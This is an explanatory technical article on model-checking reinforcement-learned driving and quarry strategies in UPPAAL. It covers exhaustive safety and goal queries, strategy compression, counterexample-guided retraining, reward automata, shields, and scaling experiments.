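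The grammar shows only which queries UPPAAL accepts. UPPAAL's published examples use exhaustive queries for constructed strategies and statistical queries for learned ones. The evidence that exhaustive checks work on learned strategies comes from the research papers. Gu and colleagues built their 2022 extension of the checker for `A<>` queries, though their robot example also includes `A[] !collide()`. Gu also ran checks of this kind on driving strategies in version 5.1.0-beta5.

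The 2022 method excludes clocks from its strategies because the checker handles whole ranges of clock values at once, and a strategy that depends on a clock might brake in one part of a range and accelerate in another. UPPAAL's learning queries still accept clocks in either pair of braces, and the grammar lets users check the resulting strategy with `A[]`. The 2022 soundness proof may not cover such a strategy.

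Position and speed pose a different problem, because UPPAAL cannot exhaustively check a model that contains floating-point numbers. Gu's models therefore store them as scaled integers, so that 2.12 becomes 21200, and update them once per sensing period. An integer keeps its value while the clocks advance, so a strategy that observes only integers cannot switch actions partway through a range of clock values.

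## How does the checker explore what the strategy allows?

To answer a query such as `A<> goal() under reach`, the checker follows every action of the environment but only the car's top-scoring actions, including ties. It starts from the model's initial state and continues until it finds a violation or has no new states left to explore. Where the car has only one controllable action, the checker follows it without checking the score table. Gu and colleagues describe this procedure for MoCReL, their 2022 method that also compresses strategies.

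Real models can have millions of states, but the same search on a model with a handful of states fits on paper.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a road has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with a pedestrian crossing in cell 2. The car starts in cell 0 with the crossing clear, and its goal is cell 3. In each turn, the car either moves forward one cell or waits. The environment then sets the crossing to clear or busy for the next turn, except that no pedestrian steps out while the car is in cell 2. If the car drives into cell 2 while the crossing is busy, it hits a pedestrian. A run ends when the car hits a pedestrian or reaches cell 3.

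Training has produced a simple strategy, which is to go unless the car is in cell 1 and the crossing is busy. The table gives the top-scoring action in each state, and the states that the environment can then bring about:

| State | Top-scoring action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0, crossing clear | Go | Cell 1 clear, cell 1 busy |
| Cell 0, crossing busy | Go | Cell 1 clear, cell 1 busy |
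| Cell 1, crossing clear | Go | Cell 2 clear |
| Cell 1, crossing busy | Wait | Cell 1 clear, cell 1 busy |
| Cell 2, crossing clear | Go | Cell 3 |

For the safety query, `A[] !collide()`, the checker can explore the states in any order. It keeps one list of states it has found but not yet explored, and another of states it has finished exploring. From cell 0 with the crossing clear, the car goes, and the environment can leave the crossing clear or make it busy, which gives two new states. From cell 1 with the crossing clear, the car enters cell 2, where no pedestrian can step out, and then reaches cell 3. From cell 1 with the crossing busy, the car waits, and both possible next states are already on the checker's lists. When no states are left to explore, the checker has reached five states, none of which is a collision, so the safety query holds.

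The checker never reached cell 0 with a busy crossing, because the frozen strategy never waits in cell 0. The table has a row for that state because the car sometimes waited there during training, when it was still trying out actions at random, and a pedestrian stepped out while it was waiting.

### Why the goal query fails

The goal query needs a different search. *Beyond Liveness* (Behrmann, Larsen and Rasmussen, 2005) quotes a distinction by the computer scientist Wang Yi: a program can check safety requirements by searching for reachable states, but to check liveness requirements, such as `A<>`, it must also detect loops. MoCReL's goal search adapts that paper's liveness algorithm, which goes back to 1997 work by Bouajjani, Tripakis and Yovine. The main change is that the score table limits what the car may do.

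The checker looks for a run on which the car never reaches its goal, so it abandons a branch as soon as the car gets there. It follows one path at a time and keeps the states of the current path on a stack. When it has explored everything that can follow a state, it moves that state from the stack to a list of passed states.

If the checker comes to a state that is already on the passed list, it can skip it, because it has already established that every run from there reaches the goal. If the state is still on the stack, the current path has returned to it without reaching the goal. The environment can then repeat the same choices forever, so the checker has found an endless run that never reaches the goal.

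Suppose the checker tries the clear crossing first. It puts cell 0, cell 1 clear and cell 2 clear on the stack, finds that the next state is the goal, and moves the last two states on the stack to the passed list. It then goes back to cell 0 and tries the busy crossing, where the car waits in cell 1. If the crossing clears, the checker reaches a passed state. If it stays busy, the next state is cell 1 busy, which is already on the stack, so the goal query fails. The counterexample is a run in which the car waits in cell 1 forever. When UPPAAL displays such a counterexample, it marks the repeating steps in red.

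A simulation, by contrast, would rarely show a long delay. If a fair coin decides each turn whether the crossing is busy, the chance that the crossing blocks the car for ten turns in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about once in 1,000 runs, and more than a third of all batches of 1,000 runs would contain no such delay. A delay that never ends has a probability of zero. If each episode lasts 20 turns, the car fails to arrive only if the crossing is busy for the car's first 18 turns in cell 1, which happens about once in 260,000 episodes.

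Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions about the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian decides by coin toss, while the checker considers everything the model allows a pedestrian to do, including standing on the crossing forever. Retraining would not help, because the car must either wait, possibly forever, or drive into a busy crossing and hit someone. The engineers have to decide whether the model describes pedestrians accurately.

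Suppose they decide that a pedestrian can block the crossing for at most three turns in a row, after which it is clear for at least one turn. The model now needs a counter for the busy turns, but the strategy does not have to observe it, so the table stays the same. After the first busy turn in cell 1, the checker finds a state with the counter at 2, then one with the counter at 3. The three busy turns are different states to the checker, even though the strategy treats them alike. From the third, the only possible next state has a clear crossing, and from there the car always arrives. The search never returns to a state on the stack, so the goal query passes.

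The slowest run now takes six turns: one to reach cell 1, three spent waiting and two to reach cell 3. Behrmann and colleagues describe how to compute the slowest run's time during the search. They add a clock that the model never resets and record its highest value in any state where the car has not yet reached the goal. If the goal query holds, that value is the shortest deadline that every run meets. If each turn takes one time unit, the clock reaches 6 just as the car enters cell 3 in the slowest run.

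A goal query with a deadline can also be written as a safety query. If a variable `turns` counts the turns, the engineers can check `A[] !(turns >= 6 && cell < 3)`, which holds if the car is never short of cell 3 after six turns. The checker needs no loop detection for this. However, the query guarantees arrival only if the turns continue, because a model that got stuck after four turns would satisfy it even if the car had not reached cell 3.

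### What happens when a row is missing

If the row for cell 1 with a busy crossing is missing, as though that situation never came up in training, the strategy allows every action there. The checker therefore follows both "wait" and "go", and "go" leads straight to a collision, so the safety query fails. The goal query also fails, because the collision ends the run before the car arrives.

In simulation, the strategy would pick one of the two actions at random and hit the pedestrian about half the time. One bad choice among the permitted actions is enough for the checker to find the strategy unsafe. TheSAME problem would remain if the table had lost only its entry for "wait" and still held a low score for "go", because "go" would then have the only score in that state, and therefore the highest.

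Safety still holds if any one of the other four rows is missing. Without the row for cell 0 clear, cell 1 clear or cell 2 clear, the car may wait in that state for ever, so the goal query fails. Without the row for cell 0 busy, both queries pass, because the strategy never reaches that state. A strategy can therefore have gaps and still be correct, as long as they are in states it never reaches or states where every available action is acceptable.

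Allowing all actions when a state is missing from the table is a cautious rule for checking. If the checker stopped exploring at that state instead, a nearly empty table could pass the safety query.

### How the checker handles clocks

Unlike the crossing, a timed automaton has clocks, and its state includes the exact value of each one. Even a single clock running from 0 to 10 therefore gives infinitely many states. To handle this, UPPAAL groups clock values into zones, which are defined by limits on individual clocks and on the differences between pairs of clocks. The checker treats a zone, together with the current locations and the values of the other variables, as one symbolic state.

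Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that starts on green with a clock $c$ at 0. It can turn red while $c$ is between 10 and 15, through either a controllable or an uncontrollable action, but nothing forces it to. After letting time pass on green, the checker has two symbolic states, one with $c$ from 10 to 15 and one with $c$ at 15 or more. In the first, the light can turn red, which resets $c$, but in the second neither action is possible. The query `A<> trafficLight.Red` therefore fails, and the counterexample is a run that stays on green until the light can no longer change.

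The MoCReL search can also reject a strategy without finding a loop. It does so if a run, before reaching the goal, enters a deadlock, meaning a state from which no further action is possible, or a state in which time can pass without limit. In either case the run goes no further. For example, a collision that ends the run at the crossing is a deadlock, and a car in a location with no time limit can wait there forever.

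The checker moves from one symbolic state to the next by performing a few operations on the whole zone. In an example from Behrmann and colleagues, clock $x$ is between 1 and 4 and clock $y$ is between 1 and 3. The automaton can leave its location when $x$ is greater than 3, and it resets $y$ when it leaves.

| Operation | Resulting zone |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 |
| Let time pass | x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x − y ≤ 3 |
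| Apply the condition x > 3 | x > 3, y ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x − y ≤ 3 |
| Reset y | x > 3 and y = 0 |

Letting time pass removes the upper limits on the two clocks, but they advance at the same rate, so the range of their difference stays the same. A zone must therefore record the differences between clocks as well as their values.

According to *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022), the most common way to store a zone is as a matrix with one limit for each pair of clocks. The matrix includes an extra clock that always reads zero, so it can also hold limits on single clocks. Once the checker has tightened every limit as far as the others imply, it can test whether one zone lies inside another by comparing their matrices entry by entry. In the goal search, this test lets the checker skip a new zone that lies inside one already on the passed list with the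 same location and variable values.

Even with zones, the search may never end. Suppose a model repeats a task that takes exactly one time unit, and resets $y$ each time but never resets $x$. The difference between the clocks is 1 after the first round, 2 after the second and so on, so every round produces a new zone. UPPAAL handles this by extrapolation, which replaces a zone with a larger one from a finite collection. If the model never compares $x$ with anything above 60, for example, the checker does not need to distinguish 61 from 6,100. The larger zone contains clock values that no run produces, but Bouyer and colleagues describe extrapolations that never make an unreachable location look reachable, as long as the model compares clocks only with constants and not with each other.

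Zones are also why MoCReL's strategies are not allowed to depend on clocks. The checker looks up the top-scoring actions only once per zone. Suppose a zone covers all values of $x$ from 0 to 10, and a strategy brakes while $x$ is below 4 and accelerates afterwards. A lookup at $x = 2$ returns "brake", so the checker would follow braking throughout the zone and miss a collision caused by accelerating at $x = 7$.

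Gu and colleagues also point out that a table with a row for every clock value would be infinitely long. They suggest storing zones in the table instead, but leave this to future work. This looks feasible for the decision trees of UPPAAL's own learning engine, because each split in such a tree is a limit on a single variable. The checker could cut the earlier zone at $x = 4$ and explore the two parts separately. But a learned tree can contain many splits, and each could add more symbolic states.

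The restriction does little harm in the quarry, where decisions depend on finished tasks, or in CommonUppRoad, where Gu and colleagues model vehicles that sense and act instantly at the end of each fixed period. Because the car always decides at the same point in the period, its strategy doesn't need the clock.

### From a random environment to an unrestricted one

UPPAAL trains and checks the strategy on what looks like the same model, but it interprets the model differently in each case. Dolog and colleagues list four interpretations that UPPAAL 5 can give a model, which differ in how the tool resolves the choices the model leaves open. For learning, it resolves them randomly. By default, it assigns a uniform distribution to delays with an upper limit, an exponential distribution to delays without one, and equal probabilities to the available discrete actions. Gu and colleagues call this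 step probabilistic quantification. UPPAAL does this internally, so engineers do not have to edit the model.

Before the check, UPPAAL removes the probabilities again from both the strategy and the environment. If two actions tie for the top score, the learned strategy chooses between them with equal probability, while the checked version allows either. Gu and colleagues call this second step abstraction.

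They then prove that the checker has not lost anything along the way. Let $P$ be the game with probabilities and $\sigma^\circ$ the learned strategy with its coin tosses. Let $G$ be the game without probabilities and $\sigma$ the strategy with its ties left open. If $\mathrm{Out}$ stands for the set of runs that a game and a strategy can produce together, the theorem is:

$$\mathrm{Out}(P \mid \sigma^\circ) \subseteq \mathrm{Out}(G \mid \sigma)$$

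In words, every run that can occur in simulation under the learned strategy is also a run that the checker has to consider. The proof extends a run one step at a time. Both games start in the same state. Now take a simulated run that belongs to both sets so far, and look at its next step:

- If the environment acts, $G$ permits the same action, because the probabilities were attached to actions that $G$ already had.
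- If the car acts, it takes one of the top-scoring actions, and $\sigma$ permits all of those.
- If time passes, $G$ and $\sigma$ permit the same delay.

The longer run therefore belongs to both sets as well, and the argument repeats for every further step.

Because of this theorem, a strategy that passes in the checked model also passes in the simulated one. For example, if no run in the larger set contains a collision, no run in the smaller set does. However, a strategy that fails in the checked model may still pass in the simulated one. In the first version of the crossing, the larger set includes the run in which the pedestrian never leaves, but a simulator that tosses coins will never produce it.

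The theorem applies to the frozen strategy. During training, the car also tries actions with low scores to learn about them, and the checker does not follow those. A strategy can therefore pass the safety query even if its training logs contain crashes.

### Removing the rows that the check never used

After training, a score table holds far more than the final strategy needs, including scores for actions that turned out badly and for states the car visited only while experimenting. For the crossing, Q-learning would store a score for both "go" and "wait" in each of the five states, for ten rows in total.

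After a pass, MoCReL deletes every row that the checker did not label. The checker labels only the top-scoring actions that it follows in states where the car has a choice. At the crossing, the goal check labels "go" in cells 0, 1 and 2 with the crossing clear, and "wait" in cell 1 with the crossing busy, so four of the ten rows remain. MoCReL deletes both rows for cell 0 with a busy crossing and the four low-scoring alternatives in the other states.

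The check has to pass before the deletion, because a failed check stops at the first counterexample, and the checker may not have visited all the states that the strategy needs. After a pass, the checker has followed every branch up to the goal, so the labels are complete.

Gu and colleagues report that this reduced the table for one quarry model, with two wheel loaders and four trucks, from almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50. The file shrank from 5.6 to 0.03 megabytes. They point out that the shorter table is also much easier for people to understand. An engineer can check whether each decision in 50 rows makes sense in an afternoon. For one small model, their results list the compressed strategy as larger than the original, at 0.1 megabytes compared with 0.02. This is presumably a slip, since deleting rows should not make a table bigger.

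Their second theorem covers the whole cycle of training, checking, retraining and compression. If the cycle ends and returns a compressed strategy $\sigma_c$ for a goal query $A\langle\rangle\,\varphi$, then

$$G \mid \sigma_c \models A\langle\rangle\,\varphi$$

which means that every run of the game under $\sigma_c$ reaches a state where $\varphi$ holds.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the check passed but some run under the compressed strategy never reaches the goal. Such a run must deadlock, wait forever or loop. The original strategy cannot permit this run, because the search would then have found it and failed. The run must therefore use an action that became available only because the deletion removed a row that the strategy needed. But the checker labels every action it follows in a state where the car has a choice, and the method never deletes labelled rows. Where the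 car has only one action, the checker sets no label, but the deletion does no harm because the car can do nothing else, so no such run exists.

The theorem holds only if the cycle ends, which is not guaranteed. It also covers only the algorithm, and the program that implements it could contain mistakes. Gu and colleagues suggest checking the compressed strategy again, which would reveal an error in the deletion step but not one in the checker.

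The guarantee also covers only the goal query. The goal search stops exploring a branch when the car arrives, so it never labels the rows that the car uses afterwards, and compression deletes them. In the quarry this makes no difference, because a separate automaton, the referee, stops all the machines once they have moved enough stone. But suppose a driving model keeps running after the car reaches its goal, and the car has to brake behind a parked lorry. The row for braking has no label from the goal check, so compression deletes it. The strategy then permits every action in that state, including driving into the lorry, and a safety query that passed before compression fails. Engineers can avoid this by also collecting labels during the safety check, or by rerunning the safety query on the compressed table.

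## What should be done when the check fails?

A failed query comes with a counterexample, and engineers can look up each of the car's decisions on that run in the score table. According to Gu and colleagues (2022), more training episodes may help if the run passes through states that training never covered. If the strategy itself recommended the action that broke the requirement, they say engineers should stop adding episodes and examine the model or the reward.

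For the crossing with the missing row, the engineers should run more training episodes, because the car hits the pedestrian in a state for which it has no scores. For the toy left turn, they have to change the rewards instead, because training covered the state with the far-off vehicle, but the rewards make turning the top-scoring action there.

The rule is a little too simple, because training can also visit a state too rarely to score its actions reliably. An action may have the top score only because the controller tried it three times during training and got lucky each time. More episodes could correct that score. Storing the number of visits next to each score helps identify such cases.

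### Finding the decision that caused the crash

The last action before a crash is often not the one to blame. Kresse and colleagues point out that the mistake may lie many steps earlier, for instance if the car is already too fast for braking to help. Suppose a car approaches a parked lorry. In each turn, it raises its speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and then moves that many cells forward. A counterexample might look like this:

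| Free cells ahead | Speed | Cells needed to stop | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Accelerate |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Keep speed |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Brake |

Braking lowers the speed to 3, and the car hits the lorry. After accelerating, the car could still have avoided the crash, because it had six free cells and needed exactly six to stop. The crash became unavoidable when the car then kept its speed. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues call such a decision a fault, meaning that safety could still be guaranteed before the action, but the action can lead to a state where it no longer can. Extra training on the last row of this table would not help, because every action there ends in a crash.

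If the goal query fails because of a loop, the engineers can look for a decision in the loop that had a better alternative. At the pedestrian crossing, no decision had one, so they had to reconsider the model.

### When no strategy could have passed

Sometimes no strategy can pass the check because the model contains no safe way to drive. Gu recommends testing for this before training, by running the `E[]` query for a safe run and the `E<>` query for a safe arrival on the model without any strategy. If either query fails, training would be a waste of time. In that case, Gu suggests letting the car make decisions more often, giving it different actions or extending the time limit.

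Passing both does not prove that a safe strategy exists. If the full search with the `control:` query finds no safe strategy, the other vehicles can prevent the car from staying safe.

In Gu's left-turn scenario, the two quick queries took less than 3 seconds together, and the full search took about 30 seconds. But the quick queries do not always save time. Across the ten CommonUppRoad scenarios, Gu and colleagues measured between 4 milliseconds and 3.2 seconds for the `E[]` query. In four of those scenarios, the query took more than twice as long as the full search, although both finished within half a second.

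### Why retraining may never end

In the 2022 method, the program increases the number of training runs after each failed check and starts again, stopping only when a check passes.

Retraining and rechecking may never produce a strategy that passes. If the model contains no correct strategy, the loop goes on forever. The same can happen if the reward favours a faulty strategy, because longer training then produces that strategy more reliably. Even with a good reward and a solvable model, training may keep missing a rare state that the checker always finds.

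Gu and colleagues report that 41 of their 50 quarry cases passed. One of the failed cases had only one wheel loader, one truck, two crushers and two chargers, with tasks of variable length. It still had no valid strategy after 100,000 training runs, which took almost two and a half hours.

CommonUppRoad's published comparison with exhaustive search counts only the final, successful round of learning, which makes learning look faster than it is. Gu and colleagues admit that learning can take longer than exhaustive search when the failed rounds are included. They still recommend learning for models that are too big to search exhaustively.

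The amount of work in the failed rounds depends partly on how quickly the engineers add episodes. The following totals assume that each round starts afresh. If the engineers begin with 500 episodes and add 500 each time until they pass at 5,000, they run 27,500 episodes in total, 5.5 times the final round. If they double the number each time and pass at 8,000, they run 15,500, less than twice the final round.

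Retraining and rechecking until a strategy passes does not weaken the result, because an exhaustive check covers every run of the model, however many earlier strategies failed. If engineers instead retrain until a strategy passes a simulated test, it may have passed by luck.

### Rewards that a model checker can examine

If the counterexample suggests that the reward is at fault, the engineers need to find out what is wrong with it. Gu proposes a reward automaton, a small state machine that runs alongside the car and whose current state determines how the rewards change. Gu's example has rewards for safety, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. During normal driving, all three rise by one per time unit. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters state S4, where the safety reward falls and the other two stay the same. Two other states lower the progress reward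 when the car moves away from its goal and the comfort reward when it accelerates or turns too hard.

Because the automaton is part of the model, UPPAAL can check it before training. One query tests whether the automaton is always in S4 when the car is too close to an obstacle. Another tests whether other rewards can ever outweigh unsafe behaviour:

```
A[] RA.S4 imply w1*iSa + w2*iCo + w3*iPr <= 0
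```

Here `RA` is the reward automaton, and `iSa`, `iCo` and `iPr` are integer copies of the rewards collected so far for safety, comfort and progress. The other three symbols are their weights. The query holds if the weighted total is never above zero while the automaton is in S4.

This is a strict test. With weights of 1, a car that drives normally for ten time units and then gets too close to an obstacle enters S4 with a total of 30, so the query fails. One remedy would be to deduct the most the car can earn in an episode whenever it enters S4. For an episode of 100 time units, that is 300.

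The query can also expose a badly designed penalty. In Gu's example, a collision divides the safety reward by a large number such as 100. This lowers a positive reward, but it raises a reward of −50 to −0.5. The rewards for progress and comfort may then push the total above zero.

In an experiment without a shield, Gu compared the automaton with a plain reward function. Learning took 20 episodes and 15.1 seconds with the automaton, compared with 500 episodes and 310.8 seconds with the plain reward function. The time saved came entirely from running fewer episodes, since each one took slightly longer with the automaton.

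The experiment covers one left-turn scenario on one laptop. Only the plain reward function includes a bonus for reaching the goal, so the automaton's structure may not explain the whole difference between the two rewards' results. But Gu chose the plain function's weights with the help of the automaton, and expects that designing them without it would have taken much longer. With a shield, the two rewards performed about the same, at 20 episodes and 15 to 16 seconds each.

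### Training from the counterexamples

A counterexample shows exactly where the strategy fails, and adding training episodes at random makes little use of that information. Gu and colleagues (2022) left it to future work to guide further training with counterexamples. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose where new training episodes begin.

The controllers are decision trees that pick one action for each region of states, similar to the trees in UPPAAL's learning engine. The verifier starts with a box (a range of values for each variable) that contains all possible starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's boundaries so that each piece has a single action, computes where each piece goes in one step, and repeats this up to a time limit. Because the boxes over-approximate the reachable states, a pass is a proof, but a failure may be a false alarm.

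If a box leaves the safe region, König and colleagues trace it back through the actions that led there. An episode that began at the violation itself would be useless, because the controller could no longer prevent it. They then draw the starting states for further training from this mixture:

$$P = p\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} U_i + (1-p)\,P_0$$

Here $P_0$ is the ordinary distribution of starting states, $m$ is the number of traced-back regions, and $U_i$ is the uniform distribution over the $i$-th region. The value of $p$ is 0.5, so half of the episodes start in the traced-back regions and the rest start normally, to keep the controller from forgetting what it could already do. The verifier then checks the new controller, which replaces the old one only if it meets an acceptance rule based on how much the verifier could prove.

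In the toy left turn, the engineers would do this by starting half of the episodes with a fast vehicle far off. If the other half also start with a far-off vehicle, and one in ten of those is fast, then 55% of the far-off vehicles in training are fast. The score for turning falls from 80 to 45 − 55, or −10, so the car learns to wait. Even if only one vehicle in a million were fast in ordinary episodes, turning would score about 0, well below the 79.1 for waiting, so the engineers would not need a collision penalty in the millions.

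König and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems and compared it with the same loop without counterexamples, where all episodes start normally. In the first problem, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach a hilltop within 200 steps. None of the 12 original controllers passed the check. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs ended with a controller that provably reaches the goal from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples. Most of the benefit therefore came from repeated training and checking, and the counterexamples added a modest amount. Few of the starting regions without a proof were false alarms, since 98.6% of them contained a real failure.

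The second problem is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Training with counterexamples raised the average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without them. The verifier could not prove any controller safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues think this is because the new training episodes stopped at step 200, while the reward was counted over 500 steps.

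Neither problem has other road users. In a timed game, starting an episode shortly before the fault may not be enough, because the simulated environment may rarely repeat the move that caused the crash. The engineers would also have to make that move more likely during training.

### What a repair can break

A change that fixes one failure can cause another. At the pedestrian crossing, suppose someone changes the action from "go" to "wait" for the state where the car is in cell 1 and the crossing is clear. The car still never hits anyone, so the safety query passes, but it now never reaches cell 3.

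Cascioli and colleagues saw something similar in experiments with controllers made of several decision trees. Their method searches for unsafe runs and finds the faults in them. It then makes the smallest change to the numbers in the trees that causes the controller to pick a different action in each faulty state, while keeping every earlier fix. They prove that with a finite number of states and unlimited time and memory, repeating these steps eventually produces a safe controller if one exists, because there are only finitely many faults to fix. If none exists, the search may return the same unsafe run forever.

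In one block-stacking test, the method corrected a single fault and a verifier then proved the controller safe. But the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92.0% to 77.7%, because the controller began to loop. In a harder version with 15 faults, the share fell from 91.8% to 37.3%. In most of the other tests, it stayed the same or rose.

The damage came from changing numbers that also affected other states. When Cascioli and colleagues changed the action only in the faulty states, about 93% of runs reached the goal in both versions. But in the harder version, this narrow repair left 0.9% of starting states unsafe, compared with 1.3% before any repair and none after the broader repair.

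Neural networks are especially prone to such side effects because all their behaviour depends on shared parameters. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) give the example of a care robot that fails only when it starts in the kitchen. After a repair, it works from the kitchen but drives unsafely in the patient's bedroom. Their method penalises changes that could make the controller unsafe from starting regions the verifier has already approved, then runs the verifier again. In two benchmarks, all the approved regions remained safe, and the method repaired 81.4% of the failed regions in one and 23.5% in the other.

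Another option is to change the controller's actions only where necessary. Kresse and colleagues' method works on controllers that divide the states into cells with one action each. It searches backwards from a failure for a point where different actions would keep the car safe, and changes only the cells involved. In a cruise-control task, it repaired all five controllers and proved them safe in about 19 seconds on average, given only a definition of which states count as a crash. Retraining with a reward based on the safety requirement took longer, and all the resulting controllers still had failures in simulation.

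Even after a small patch, the engineers have to repeat every query on the strategy, including those that passed before. The patch does not alter runs that never reach a changed row, so any new violation must occur in a run that does. Kresse and colleagues therefore save time by resuming the check from the earliest step that the patch affects.

| What the engineers changed | What they need to run again |
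|---|---|
| Training length or reward | The safety, goal and deadline queries on the new strategy |
| A few rows of the score table | The same queries, though a tool may be able to reuse the search up to the first changed row |
| The model of the car or its surroundings | The quick queries without a strategy, then all queries on the strategy, with new training if the car's actions changed or a query fails |

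## How large a problem can be checked, and is it better to build safety in first?

Engineers can avoid some rounds of retraining by computing a shield, the set of safe state-action pairs, before the car starts to learn. But this requires an exhaustive search, which runs out of time or memory on large models.

### What a shield permits

The car approaching the parked lorry, which can change its speed by at most one per turn, shows how a shield comes about. One way to compute the shield is to start with all states without a collision and cross out those in which every action can lead to a collision. The next round crosses out the states in which every action can lead to a collision or to a state that is already crossed out, and so on until nothing changes. What remains is the largest set $W$ of collision-free states such that

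$$s \in W \;\Rightarrow\; \exists a\;\, \forall s'\; \bigl(s \xrightarrow{a} s' \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in W\bigr)$$

From every state in $W$, the car has at least one action that keeps it in $W$, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly these actions.

With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, the car moves one cell forward even if it brakes, so the first round crosses this state out. With two free cells and a speed of 3, braking leaves the car with no free cells and a speed of 2, so the second round crosses that state out too. In the end, a state with speed $v$ remains if it has at least $v(v-1)/2$ free cells, and the car may change its speed to $v'$ if it has at least $v'(v'+1)/2$ free cells.

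| Free cells ahead | Speed | Actions the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Accelerate, keep speed, brake |
| 6 | 4 | Brake |
| 10 | 0 | Accelerate, stay put |

The shield forbids keeping the same speed with six free cells left, the decision that made the crash unavoidable, but still allows the car to accelerate one turn earlier.

The shield is sound because no permitted action leads out of $W$. It is complete because the search removes a state only if no strategy can keep the car safe from there. The shield is also permissive: it keeps every safe action, even those that do not help the car reach its goal. UPPAAL's documentation describes it as the union of all safe strategies, which does not account for progress and may contain infinite loops.

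A car can switch between safe strategies and remain safe, since every permitted action leads to a state from which it can still stay safe. But switching between strategies that each reach the goal can prevent the car from arriving. For example, if one strategy drives clockwise round a block and another anticlockwise, a car that keeps switching between them can go back and forth forever. A shield therefore does not guarantee arrival. At the lorry, the car may stand still indefinitely with ten free cells ahead. Gu and colleagues note that the shield for their left turn would even let the car drive straight on and turn back later.

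Learning inside the shield usually removes such detours, but not always, so the engineers still need the goal query. They could instead have UPPAAL search for a strategy that always reaches the goal, but according to the documentation such a strategy gives only one action in each state, which leaves nothing to learn. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about shields meant to preserve liveness as well as safety.

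*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places a shield either before the learner, where it lists the safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. Engineers can also train without a shield and add one only when the controller goes into use. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared this with shielding from the start. In their cruise-control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The average score (lower is better) was 6,912 with the shield in place during training and 11,371 when they added it afterwards. A controller trained without a shield may depend heavily on actions that the shield later forbids. They also tried penalties for unsafe behaviour instead of a shield. Larger penalties made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety.

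### Why a frozen strategy is easier to search

Checking a frozen strategy is also an exhaustive search, but usually of fewer states. To compute a shield, UPPAAL has to consider every action the car could take, while the check considers only the top-scoring ones. Suppose the car and its environment each have three options per period. Over ten periods, the open game allows 9¹⁰ sequences of moves, or about 3.5 billion. With the car's choices fixed, 3¹⁰ remain, or about 59,000. The difference in the number of states is smaller, because many sequences lead to the same state. But the states the car can reach under a strategy are always a subset of those it can reach in the open game.

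How much freezing the strategy reduces the search depends on the model. It does not reduce the environment's choices, so in dense traffic most of the branching may remain. Ties and missing rows in the score table also add branches. A search of the open game, meanwhile, does not always visit every state. Gu and colleagues point out that UPPAAL's algorithm builds the state space as it goes and may finish before exploring all of it.

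### Longer journeys in CommonUppRoad

The CommonUppRoad experiments ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The first covered ten scenarios of ten time units each, and Gu and colleagues obtained a shield for every one, in 54 milliseconds to 28.9 seconds. The slowest was the scenario in which two moving vehicles came close to the car. In four scenarios, computing the shield took less than 0.2 seconds and learning inside it took 6 to 16 seconds, so at this scale the exhaustive search was often faster than the learning.

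The second experiment lengthened the journey in one of these scenarios. The time to compute the shield grew exponentially, while the time to learn inside it grew linearly. The shield took 2.3 seconds to compute at ten time units. If, for illustration, that time doubled with every extra unit, it would reach about 40 minutes at 20 units and almost four weeks at 30. Learning can't start until the shield is finished, so its linear growth does not avoid this delay.

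Learning without a shield also took less time than computing a shield. But the published times exclude the failed rounds, and Gu and colleagues do not report separate times for the checks. The experiment therefore shows that learning scales well with the length of the journey, but not how well the whole cycle of learning, checking and retraining scales.

### More machines, more tasks and uncertain times

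The quarry paper on MCRL compares the two approaches more directly. Gu and colleagues used exhaustive search to find a strategy that always finishes every task by a deadline, and compared this with learning followed by a check. They tested two versions of the learning step, one built into UPPAAL and one in an external library. These are the times for three tasks at three locations:

| Machines | Exhaustive search | Learning, built-in | Learning, external |
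|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 4 | 18.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| 5 | 53.8 minutes | 38.2 seconds | 53.0 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 7.9 minutes | 14.8 minutes |

The search explored 764,001 states for four machines and 33 million for five, 44 times as many. If the number kept growing at that rate, six machines would need well over a billion.

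Learning scaled better, but its running time still grew much faster than the number of machines. With the external library, adding a sixth machine made learning about 17 times slower, and the number of simulated runs rose from 10,000 to 100,000. Even if the trend got no worse, learning with eight machines would take days.

But with only two machines and more tasks, exhaustive search was faster. It needed 1 second for eight tasks and 3.9 seconds for ten, while the built-in learning needed 3.4 and 33.7 minutes. With ten tasks, fewer than one learning attempt in ten produced a strategy that covered every case. Gu and colleagues explain that the built-in learning used only runs that finished all the tasks, and random simulation rarely produces such runs when there are many tasks. MoCReL also learns from unsuccessful runs, which may help, but its published experiments stop at six tasks.

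The MoCReL experiments also went up to six machines, on a much larger computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. Gu and colleagues write in the MoCReL paper that their earlier exhaustive planner handled fewer than five machines, and only with fixed task times. This does not quite match the table above, where an improved version of that planner solved the five-machine case in under an hour. In both accounts, the limit for exhaustive search was around five machines, which matters because Volvo's quarries use between two and eight.

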